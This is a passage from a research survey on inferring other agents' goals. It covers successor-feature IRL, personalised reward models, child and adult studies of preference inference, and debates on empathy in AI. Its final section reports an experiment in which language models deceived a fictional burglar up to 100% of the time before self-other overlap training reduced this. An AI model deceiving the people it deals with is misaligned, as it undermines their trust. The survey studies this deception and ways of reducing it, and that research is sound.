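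For example, suppose an agent stands at the entrance to two one-way corridors. The left corridor has lava on the first step and a green pellet on the second. The right corridor has a red pellet on the third step. With γ = 0.9, the successor features are:

| Action | Lava | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

For the first agent, going left is worth −10 + 0.9 = −9.1 and going right is worth 0. For the second, left is worth −10 and right is worth 0.81. For the fireproof agent that likes green, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0, so it goes left. An observer with this table can use any of these agents' three weights to work out its choice, without solving a new planning problem for each agent.

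It can also work backwards. Under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, the probability of going left is

σ(w_lava + 0.9 w_green − 0.81 w_red), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The observer can learn only the sum inside the brackets from repeated choices at this entrance, so it needs other maps to separate the three weights. On an open map, the successor features also depend on where the agent goes next, so they can differ between agents with different goals.

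*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) learns the components, φ, from recorded actions. For each agent, it finds successor features ψ and weights that predict the agent's actions, then recovers φ using φ(s, a) = ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′). All agents must share the same φ. The paper proves that an exact solution explains the demonstrations but leaves the usual ambiguity from potential shaping. In a grid with coloured coins, three of the learned components responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins.

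The observer also pursues its own tasks and uses the same components to predict its own rewards. In a simulated roundabout, an observer with experience of its own tasks correctly predicted about 95% of other drivers' actions in recordings it had not trained on, compared with about 80% for an observer without that experience.

This result supports the idea that an observer's own experience can help it model others, even if their goals differ. However, the observer had already studied other recordings of the same drivers, so they were not new to it. Practising may also have helped because it taught the observer how the cars move. In addition, the researchers measured predicted actions rather than inferred rewards. A separate test showed that the learner could adapt to a new goal in one episode, but in that test it received its own rewards for the goal.

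### Practising before watching a stranger

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) came closer to the central question. In its method, BASIS, the observer first practises several tasks with known rewards and learns the components, the successor features and a set of weights for each task. It then watches a demonstrator with a goal that was not among those tasks. The observer's first estimate of the demonstrator's weights is the average of the weights from practice, which acts as a default G that it can revise.

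In a fruit-picking grid, the observer practised collecting one kind of fruit at a time, while the demonstrator had an 80% preference for red fruit, 20% for orange and none for green. In two driving simulators, the demonstrator had a new combination of preferred speed, lane and following distance but, as in the practice tasks, also avoided collisions.

BASIS estimated the fruit-picker's reward more accurately from 100 demonstrations than the competing methods did from 1,000. On the simulated highway, its error was lower than theirs after a single demonstration. Removing the practice stage increased the error in all three environments. This was clearest in the roundabout, the most complex environment, where the version without practice performed poorly.

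Abdulhai and colleagues also compared practising tasks with watching other agents perform them. An observer that had the same network as BASIS but had watched the tasks instead of practising them did worse, although it had also learned the earlier tasks less well by the time the new demonstrator appeared. BASIS inferred the reward more accurately, but after 10,000 demonstrations, an agent trained on that inferred reward still scored 15 points below the fruit-picker's 40.

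These experiments are good evidence that experience with related tasks can make an unfamiliar agent's reward easier to infer. They mainly support the use of shared components. The version without practice lacked the components, the default weights and any prior knowledge of how actions change the world, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of knowing that collisions are bad.

Chang and colleagues, whose GRID method uses a shared reward instead, call successor features elegant but hard to optimise when the components are not known beforehand, and suggest this may be why few researchers have adopted them. The simpler idea of a weighted sum of components has spread to language models, where successor features are unnecessary because each choice the observer sees takes only one step.

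### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which is a network that scores answers. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

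where r is the score. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is σ(1), or 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

This is the softmax rule with two options. The rater's choice has no later consequences in the model, so potential shaping does not arise. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

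An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time. A personal reward model can avoid this by giving user u the score

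r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + …

where the components might measure qualities such as brevity or formality. The developer learns the components from many users. For a new user, the program keeps them fixed and estimates only the weights.

### A few questions for each new user

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, PReF. It asks each new user 10 to 20 questions, and chooses each pair of answers to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible. With 15 chosen questions, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

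Most of the tests used language models to simulate users. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated users had two preferences, such as for short answers or formal ones. PReF outperformed a single common reward model after five answers from a new user. A separate model for each user, with no shared components, needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. However, the researchers had built all the users from the same seven attributes, so the method's assumption that users' preferences share components was true by design.

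Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using the components it had learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

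The components were therefore useful for real people who had not helped create them. But the volunteers did not see answers chosen by a common reward model. If most of them liked more detail than GPT-4o gave, they might also have preferred the common model's answers in most comparisons.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so it treats a person as a mixture of shared tastes. With nine comparisons from each new simulated user, it correctly predicted 93.3% of choices, while a common model correctly predicted 86.4%. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries, LoRe had only about four comparisons from each new user. Its reported accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 61.0% for the common model.

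### The large advantage disappears with real users

Later tests did not reproduce that ten-point advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRe and PReF with a common model and with its own method, VRF. VRF represents each user by a range of likely preferences instead of a single estimate. It gives more weight to informative comparisons and makes less confident predictions when the components disagree about which answer is better.

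The table shows accuracy for new users. The two groups used different underlying networks, so the useful comparison is within each row:

| Users | Tested by | Common model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very varied | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.3% | – |
| Simulated, very varied | Lee and colleagues | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Real, rating summaries | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | – |
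| Real, rating summaries | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Real, PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| Real, PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

VRF beat the common model by only 1.4 points on PRISM, and that lead may not come from personal weights. When Lee and colleagues removed the part of the training that allows for disagreement between components, VRF's accuracy fell to 58.1%, below that of the common model, which was always trained without it. But VRF gave more realistic probabilities on PRISM, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the common model.

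A bug explains at least some of the difference between the LoRe results. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce the published accuracies, and LoRe's developers told them that an error in the released data-processing code had affected the figures.

Eldagla and colleagues then ran a test that separates the two forms of sharing. Their method, RBD, writes each user's weights as

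w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is personal. The w̄ part of the score is a shared reward G, and the δ_u part is S_u. Both use the same components. Setting δ_u to zero shows how much of the model's accuracy comes from G alone.

The first test used 200 people from a dataset called Community Alignment, half of whom had made more than about 225 comparisons. A general-purpose reward model predicted 64% of their held-out choices, and RBD predicted 67%. Removing everyone's personal weights, δ_u, changed RBD's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal weights did not help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's weights.

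To test the method on new people, they learned the components and w̄ from 140 people and estimated only δ_u for the other 60. With five comparisons from each new person, the personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The loss disappeared as the number of comparisons rose to 50, but the personal weights never improved accuracy. For these 60 people, the shared weights alone beat the general-purpose model by 2.9 points.

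What most people liked also predicted what new people liked, which is evidence for a shared additive term. But both versions of the model contained this term, w̄, so the experiment did not test whether knowing it makes the personal part, δ_u, easier to estimate.

The method can find personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users who often disagreed, so that no single reward model could predict them well. In one test, a common set of weights predicted 52% of choices, and each user's own weights predicted 91%. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the data per person was enough to reveal a strong preference. Real personal preferences may be weaker or less consistent, or may depend on qualities that the network's representation of the text does not capture in a simple way.

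Other recent methods are designed to reduce the need for labelled comparisons. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's few choices with a large pool of unrated answers, whose labels it estimates separately for each user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks answers without any labelled comparisons from the user. On three datasets, the text it selected overlapped with a reference text as much as the text selected by the best method it tested that combines shared components. Labelled comparisons may therefore not be the most useful information to collect about a new person.

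### People unlike the training population

To predict strangers well, a developer needs data from many people, not just many comparisons. Barreto and colleagues prove this with a bound on the difference between a reward model's average error on its training data and its average error across the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the difference is at most

(1 / 3m) × [ g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B)) ]

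with probability 1 − p, where g = ln(2/p). A measures how much the model's error varies between one person's choices, and B measures how much its average error varies between people. More comparisons per person shrink the A term but not the B term.

For example, let A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and p = 0.05, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
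| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Barreto and colleagues show that 1,000 people who each make one comparison give a better guarantee than 100 people who each make unlimited comparisons. They also show that if everyone has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between people generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy. In their experiments with language models, personal weights helped more when there were more raters and when the raters disagreed more. This fits the difference between the results for simulated users, whom researchers gave very different tastes, and those for real users.

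The bound applies only if the new users come from the same population as the raters. Bose, Lee, Eldagla and their colleagues all drew their new users from the same datasets as their training users, so their results provide little evidence about people from a different population. Even within one population, methods can overfit to their training users. In Lee and colleagues' test with very varied simulated users, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for its training users but only 81.1% for new ones, which was worse than the common model.

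If a person dislikes what most people like, a shared term mispredicts their preferences until the observer has enough evidence to outweigh it. Shared components can still describe this person if the weights can be negative. In the test with 60 simulated users, RBD predicted 89% of choices with one component, because users could weight it positively or negatively. LoRe, which does not allow negative weights, predicted 51% with one component and needed a second to reach 89%.

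Neither approach works if the person cares about something missing from the components. Suppose an observer knows only about lava, green pellets and red pellets, and meets an agent that collects blue ones. No choice of weights describes this agent, so the observer may decide that it likes whatever lies near the blue pellets. More raters would not necessarily solve the problem. Ng and colleagues point out that data from raters generally cannot reveal a feature that all of them ignore.

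PReF and LoRe keep their components fixed for a new user, so a few comparisons can be enough. MandRIL adjusts its whole network, and it kept its advantage on maps with objects that did not appear in training. Adjusting the whole network lets an observer learn about a new kind of goal, but it leaves more to estimate from the same few demonstrations.

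## Studies of how people infer what others want

A person who meets a stranger also has little behaviour to go on, and must decide how far to assume that the stranger is like them. Psychologists have studied this problem in infants, children and adults. Many of their experiments show what people habitually assume, but only some show whether the assumption makes people's guesses more accurate, which requires comparing those guesses with what the other person wants.

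### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether infants would offer someone a food that the infants themselves disliked. They let 81 infants of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months taste crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, showing pleasure at one and disgust at the other. For some infants she liked the crackers, as they did, and for the others she liked the broccoli. She then held out a hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some, so the infants had to work out what she wanted from her earlier reactions.

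Many infants gave her nothing, including 68% of the younger group and 30% of the older one. The table shows how many of the others offered the food that she liked:

| Age | Experimenter likes crackers | Experimenter likes broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% (13 of 18) | 13% (1 of 8) |
| 18 months | 76% (22 of 29) | 69% (18 of 26) |

The 14-month-olds projected their own preference onto the experimenter, much as Empathic DQN projects its values onto another agent. Most of the 18-month-olds gave up that assumption when her reactions contradicted it. The change seems to happen at around 18 months. When she liked broccoli, the younger half of the 18-month-olds were right only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for the older half.

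The result for 14-month-olds comes from only eight infants. At that age, 81% gave nothing when the experimenter liked broccoli, compared with 54% when she liked crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of the infants had noticed that her taste conflicted with their own but did not yet know how to interpret this.

Six 18-month-olds held out a piece of food and then pulled it back, and they did this only with food that both they and the experimenter liked. This suggests that they knew what she wanted but did not want to give it up. Their selfish behaviour was therefore evidence that they understood her, whereas considerate behaviour in the simulations was only weak evidence that an observer understood another agent.

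This experiment measures accuracy, since the experimenter had shown which food she liked. But how much projecting reduces accuracy depends on how often people's tastes differ, and the researchers made them differ for about half of the infants. If nine in ten adults shared the infants' taste, then given the success rates in the table, the 14-month-olds would be right 66% of the time and the 18-month-olds 75%, so projecting would be only slightly less accurate.

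Parents report this ability at a later age than the experiment found it. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents whether their child understood that other people might like something, such as broccoli, that the child did not. By their answers, half of children understand this at 28 to 29 months and three quarters at 32 to 33 months. Parents may overlook an ability that a child rarely shows at home. The experiment also made the problem unusually easy, with only two foods and an obvious reaction to each just before the request. It therefore does not show that most 18-month-olds routinely allow for differences in taste.

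Researchers also disagree about what the successful infants understood. *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) points out that an infant could pass by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, just as rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for people. Such an infant would have learned the preference of a type of agent, not of one person, and would offer broccoli to the next adult too. A test with two adults who liked different foods could show whether infants attribute preferences to individuals or to types of agent.

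Schünemann and colleagues tested children's understanding of "wicked" desires, such as wanting to hurt someone, which seem good only to the person who has them. Young children reported these desires as accurately as neutral ones, and more accurately than false beliefs. Children this young can apparently attribute a goal to someone without regarding it as good for that kind of person.

### Evidence that people differ

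An infant can reasonably start by assuming that everyone has the same tastes. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, compare the hypothesis that all people share a single set of preferences with the hypothesis that each person has their own, either of which a child might hold. Under both, people choose by the softmax rule, and an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, as in the models with shared components.

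The hypothesis that people have separate preferences is more flexible than the hypothesis that they share one, so its predictions are spread over more possible outcomes. A Bayesian learner therefore favours the simpler hypothesis of a shared preference until there is enough evidence that people differ. Suppose a child picks crackers over broccoli in nine of ten choices, and a parent does so in seven of ten. If the learner starts with even odds on the two hypotheses and treats every rate of choosing crackers as equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 59% to a shared preference. After a hundred choices by each person, in the same proportions, that probability is 1%.

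Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who sees its own choices and those of a parent and a sibling, whose tastes are similar but not identical. As the simulated child saw more choices, its prediction of what the experimenter who liked broccoli would want shifted from crackers to broccoli, as the infants' offers did. The simulation matched the infants more closely when the simulated child began 90% sure that everyone's preferences were the same. These results show that a rational learner could develop as the infants did, but they don't show that infants make these calculations.

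In terms of the earlier weighted average, the child starts with a very small τ² (the variance of the differences between people) and increases it with experience, an adjustment Empathic DQN cannot make.

The model also predicts that stronger evidence of an unusual taste should help infants in the middle of this change. Lucas and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and Xu (2011) in which 16-month-olds watched someone choose a boring toy six times. When the person had passed over a larger number of exciting toys, 44% of the infants later offered the boring one. When only boring toys had been available, 9% did.

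Somewhat older children make the same distinction, taking account of what an agent could have chosen instead, as an IRL observer does. In an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box, and three- and four-year-olds then chose a toy for it. Each child did this twice, with different toys. On average, they picked the toy the puppet had taken 1.67 times out of two when that toy had made up 18% of the box, 1.29 times when it had made up half, and 0.96 times when the box had held nothing else. A puppet choosing at random would take five discs in a row about once in 5,000 attempts from the first box and once in 32 from the second. The third box held only discs, so taking them was no evidence of a preference.

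### Costs for everyone and costs for one person

An agent's choices depend on the costs of its options as well as on what it likes. *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2015) proposes that children expect other people to weigh rewards against costs, and see both as partly the same for everyone and partly specific to each person. For example, a high shelf is harder for anyone to reach than a low one, but it is even harder for someone who climbs badly.

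The researchers ran four experiments with five- and six-year-olds. Children who knew what two characters preferred could use the characters' choices to work out which one was less capable. Children who knew what the characters were capable of could work out what the characters preferred.

Knowing part of what drives a choice can help an observer infer the rest. Suppose two puppets each take a cracker from a low box and leave a cookie on a high one. Their identical behaviour cannot show which is the worse climber. But if a child knows that one puppet likes both treats equally, and so had no reason to climb, while the other much prefers cookies, the child can infer that the cookie lover probably has trouble climbing.

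This resembles using a known part of the reward to infer the rest. It also shows how an observer can confuse ability with preference, a simple case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The children could design tests to find out what was limiting a character, much as the observer in Amin and colleagues' proof chooses informative tasks. The experimenters told the children the known part, but an observer usually has to estimate it.

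### Projection and false consensus

Adults also project their own preferences onto others. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, and those who refused estimated 33%. Ross and colleagues called this the *false consensus effect*. People who make a choice think it is more common than it seems to people who make the opposite choice.

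The two groups could not both be right about the same population, but that doesn't mean that either reasoned badly. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about other people, because it is a sample of one from the population. Consider a student who initially thinks that every possible rate of agreement, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. After learning the answers of n people, of whom k agreed, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate of

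(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For a student who knows only their own answer, this is 2/3 if they agreed and 1/3 if they refused. Two students who reason correctly can therefore differ by 33 percentage points, and the groups in the 1977 experiment differed by 29.

The argument depends on what else the person knows. If the student also knows the answers of ten others, five of whom agreed, the formula gives 54% if the student agreed and 46% if not. Someone who still said 67% would be giving their own choice too much weight. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people tend to make this mistake, relying on their own answers even when they know how others answered. Dawes's argument also assumes that the person is a typical member of the population. A vegetarian who knows that most people eat meat has good reason not to assume that others share their preference.

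In 1987, Stephen Hoch tested whether people project their own attitudes onto others too much. He had people predict the attitudes of others, compared their predictions with the real answers, and examined whether putting more or less weight on their own attitudes would have made them more accurate. Many would have been more accurate if they had projected more.

The earlier weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's own attitude, used as a prediction, has an expected squared error of 1, and their other knowledge about the target has an error of 4. The best weight on their own attitude is then 0.8. A person who uses a weight of 0.5 to avoid projection has an error of 1.25, which is worse than the error of 1 from projecting completely. But if the target is so different that the person's own attitude has an error of 9, the best weight is about 0.31, so 0.5 is too high.

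Hoch's result fits the simulations in which a prior from other tasks was most useful when the observer had few demonstrations. It also helps explain why using one's own attitude to predict other people's can improve predictions, even though it looks like a bias. However, an observer with good data about a population, such as Eldagla and colleagues' reward model, does not need to rely on its own attitude.

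### Copying someone with the same tastes

People can also use someone with similar tastes as a guide to what they themselves would like. Fawcett and Markson (2010), whose experiments Lucas and colleagues also model, showed two-year-olds two adults with opposite tastes in toys. Each adult then said that a new, hidden toy was her favourite. Children whose tastes matched one adult's tended to choose her hidden toy. They relied on her less when the hidden object was food, so they did not assume that someone who shared their taste in toys shared all their tastes.

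Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested 150 adults in a gridworld much like those in the simulations. Participants earned points by collecting coloured gems and lost one point for each step. They first watched two simulated agents, one with the same reward function as the participant and one that valued the gems differently. Both agents also lost a point per step, so the step penalty was a shared reward and the gem values were agent-specific.

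The researchers then hid some of the information that participants needed, to see whom they would follow. Each test had two levels:

| What participants did not know | Participants who followed the agent with their reward function |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72 in both levels |
| What the new gems were worth | 50 and 55 of 72 |
| What the new gems were worth, with two unfamiliar agents to follow | 52 and 41 of 78 |

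In the last test, participants had seen that each unfamiliar agent made the same choices as one of the original agents, but they had never been able to compare its choices with their own. They had to reason that if agent 1 shared their tastes and agent 3 chose like agent 1, agent 3 probably shared their tastes too. In the first level, 67% followed the right agent. In the second, participants did no better than chance, perhaps because some wanted to find out what the other gem was worth.

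Taylor-Davies and colleagues report that many participants seemed not to understand the task, and 53 said they had chosen at random. Only 16 of the 78 in the last test mentioned looking for the agent that resembled the earlier one. Another possible explanation is that participants thought both original agents wanted the same gems but one was better at getting them. The instructions described the agents as equally capable, but the researchers did not test whether participants believed this.

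The experiment shows that people use similarity to choose whom to copy. It can't show how often this works outside the game, because the researchers designed the agents so that those who agreed about some gems agreed about all of them. Real tastes may be less consistent, as Eldagla and colleagues' results for PRISM suggest. If someone's past choices are a poor guide even to their own later choices, finding a person who made similar choices is unlikely to help much.

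Taylor-Davies and colleagues also did not test whether the shared penalty for walking made the agents' goals easier to infer. In a variation of their game, they could tell only half of the participants that the agents lose points for walking, show everyone the same routes, and ask which gem each agent liked best.

### Learning the values of a group

Projection may work partly because people learn their values from those around them. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could learn how much weight to give the welfare of different people, such as relatives, friends and strangers. The hierarchical model estimates each individual's weights together with the typical weights of their group. After observing a few decisions by a few people, the learner can form reasonable expectations about someone in the group whom it has never met.

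The learner also moves its own values closer to those of the people it cares about. The template methods described earlier take the observer's values, and any similarity to the other agent's, as given. In this model, the learner's values resemble its neighbours' because it learned from them, so it should predict people from its own community better than outsiders. The evidence comes from simulations, though, which show that such learning is possible but not how accurately people do it.

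*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate the values of real groups. The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of *Overcooked*. Each participant controlled a chef who cooked onion soup near a supply of onions. A second chef had to walk much further for onions and repeatedly called for help. Participants could pass this chef an onion, but that took time they could have used to make their own soup. They did not know that a computer controlled the second chef.

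In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained a separate reward function on each group's movements. Putting onions in one's own pot had a high value in both. As a fraction of that value, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's. The groups therefore had the same goal of cooking but differed in how much they valued helping.

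These values are group averages and poorly predict how much any one person will share. The reported means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing between individuals. Predicting a new person's sharing from their group's average instead of everyone's average would therefore reduce the expected squared error by only about 4%. Culture may not explain all of the difference between the groups, because the White group was 78% women and the Latino group 52%, and gender also appeared to influence how much participants shared.

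The reward functions also do not show why people helped. Villin and Dimitrakakis's proof that an observer can separate an agent's concern for others from its own rewards assumes that the agent has different partners. In the round that supplied the training data, every participant had the same kind of partner, so someone who cared about the other chef and someone who only disliked ignoring a request would have looked alike.

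Participants also helped more after they had been helped themselves. In the second round, they moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them had a partner who gave them onions. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared about twice as much as they had at first, while the others shared about as much as before. An observer that treats the reward for helping as fixed would miss this change.

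Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the learned values would carry over to new situations. In six other kitchen layouts, the reward function learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more strongly than the one learned from White participants. The researchers then used the values for onions as values for money in a game where an agent could keep its savings or donate to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's values also gave more in this game.

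No people played the donation game, so this result shows that the difference between the reward functions carried over, not that it correctly predicted how people would behave. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that values learned in one game may not apply in another. They cite a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

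## Whether people and AI systems share enough for this to work

People can use themselves as a guide to other people partly because they have similar bodies and often grow up among people with similar values. An AI system with some human-like reward, such as an aversion to harm, might be able to use that reward to understand people in the same way. It would take the motives it shares with a person as given and infer only the rest from the person's behaviour.

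A machine may have no body to hurt, so what injures a person may not affect its reward. Suppose a kitchen robot with steel grippers watches someone cross the room for an oven glove before lifting a hot pan. The robot's reward function has no penalty for touching hot metal. If the robot uses that function as a template for the person's, it may conclude that the person likes gloves rather than that they want to avoid a burn.

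The robot could still watch many people, or read what they write, and learn that they avoid burns. Its G would then describe what people have in common, just as Chang and colleagues' G describes a population that need not include the observer. An observer can therefore use a shared reward to infer another agent's objective without having that reward itself. But the robot could not find this G in its own experience, which is where Bussmann and colleagues suggested looking, and knowing that burns hurt people would not give it a reason to prevent burns.

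### Whether concern for others arises by default

In a 2023 essay, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that concern for others may arise without a special mechanism. A brain receives reward from a few simple signals, such as pain, but has to predict reward in situations it has never met. It therefore learns a reward model, which maps its representation of a situation to an expected reward. "I burn my hand" and "she burns her hand" involve many of the same concepts, so their representations are similar. A reward model that has learned that the first is bad may predict that the second is bad too, even if the underlying reward is purely selfish. By the same argument, an AI system with a learned reward model might come to care about people if it represented their situations much like its own.

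Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms bear on AI safety, argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that further learning would remove this effect. Tofu and feta look alike, but people form separate opinions of them once they have tasted both. People can likewise learn to distinguish eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, because only eating it brings a taste and a full stomach. Whenever the reward model predicts a reward for the friend's meal, no reward arrives, and the learning algorithm corrects the prediction.

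For example, suppose an agent loses 10 points when it is burned, and its reward model at first predicts a loss of 6 when someone else is burned. If each observation removes 30% of the error, the predicted loss falls to 4.2 after one observation, 1.0 after five and 0.2 after ten.

Byrnes accepts that some of the overlap would last. Thinking about a friend eating tofu probably still uses some of the same neurons as thinking about eating it oneself, because both involve the idea of tofu. This overlap helps people simulate each other, but Byrnes argues that they can do so with any motive or none. An observer could therefore keep using itself as a template for inference after it had stopped caring about the result.

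Millidge replied that the brain might turn the predicted feeling into real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes found this a bit vague but agreed that a specific evolved mechanism could preserve the effect. In that case, learning a reward model would not be enough to produce concern for others. A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied instead that other people's well-being often predicts one's own. A young animal that depends on its group is more likely to eat when the group does well, so its reward model is correct to predict reward from the group's well-being. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that adolescents often care little about their parents' well-being even while they still depend on them.

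Byrnes has the better argument about an agent that keeps learning from its own rewards and can tell itself apart from others. His argument is weaker for an AI system whose developer stops training it, because some concern for others could survive in situations that training never covered. A designer can also prevent the correction by fitting the reward model only to the agent's own experience. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned this way, so an apple that another agent ate never counted as a prediction error. In both cases, the concern depends on how the system was trained.

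### What people may have that machines lack

Byrnes later proposed a mechanism that could preserve people's concern for others. In *Social drives 1*, he suggests that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces a *sympathy reward*, which is pleasure when a friend seems happy and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. These are rewards rather than mistaken predictions, so further learning would not remove them.

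The circuit must also respond to suffering that a person knows about but cannot see. Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this could work. Evolution can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is nearby. If the belief produced only a predicted punishment, a person would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises from the sight to the belief before it sends the reward signal, so that the belief produces a real punishment. News that a friend abroad is in distress could hurt for the same reason.

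This account is a hypothesis about the brain. If it is roughly right, people have an innate reward that depends on other people's feelings, and a machine would have nothing similar unless someone built it in.

A copy of the human mechanism might also have its faults. Byrnes argues that the reward changes sign for an enemy, so the enemy's suffering becomes pleasant. People can also avoid the displeasure of seeing someone suffer by looking away or by no longer seeing them as a person. Sympathy can motivate an observer to help, but the observer still has to work out what the other person wants. A sympathy reward doesn't correct false projection, because a sympathetic but inattentive person may want others to have what they themselves would enjoy.

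### Assuming that a person wants what the model wants

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes building a motive to help into language models. Hewson defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward. The model cannot observe that reward, so Hewson assumes that it is the same as the model's own reward, applied from the other's position. The proposed training procedure has four steps:

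1. The model replies to a person's message.
2. The model writes the person's next message on their behalf.
3. The program swaps the names in the conversation, so that the model appears to have written the person's message.
4. The program trains the model on the reward that it would have received for that message.

If the model's reward is G + S_m and the person's is G + S_p, this estimate of the person's reward is wrong by S_m − S_p. It is accurate only if their agent-specific rewards, S_m and S_p, are similar.

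People and the model are unlikely to share enough rewards for this to work in Hewson's proposal, because part of the model's reward comes from human feedback on its answers. Someone who has burned a hand wants the pain to stop and gains nothing from writing a message that raters would like. A model trained this way might learn to get well-written replies from people, whether or not their pain has stopped.

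Hewson acknowledges that the assumption "will be far from the truth" and suggests learning the person's reward and policy from their behaviour instead, which is the problem IRL tries to solve. Hewson did not test the proposal in an experiment. The proposal also covers only the person in the conversation, so the model might please that person by harming someone else.

### Self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took a different approach by changing how a language model represents other people. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in who had the goal. In one prompt, the model had the goal of stealing an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob had that goal and the model had to suggest a room to him. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference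 between its internal activity on the two prompts.

In the main test, the model knew which of two rooms held an expensive object. The prompt told it that both it and Bob wanted to steal the object, and Bob asked where it was. The researchers counted pointing Bob to the other room as deception. The table shows how often three models deceived him in this test and in two others that did not appear in training:

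| Test | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Main test, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Main test, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98% of the time in the treasure hunt and the escape room. The training therefore carried over well in the two larger models but poorly in the smallest. It also slightly lowered the larger models' scores on a general test of ability. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that these simplified scenarios may not represent more complex tasks.

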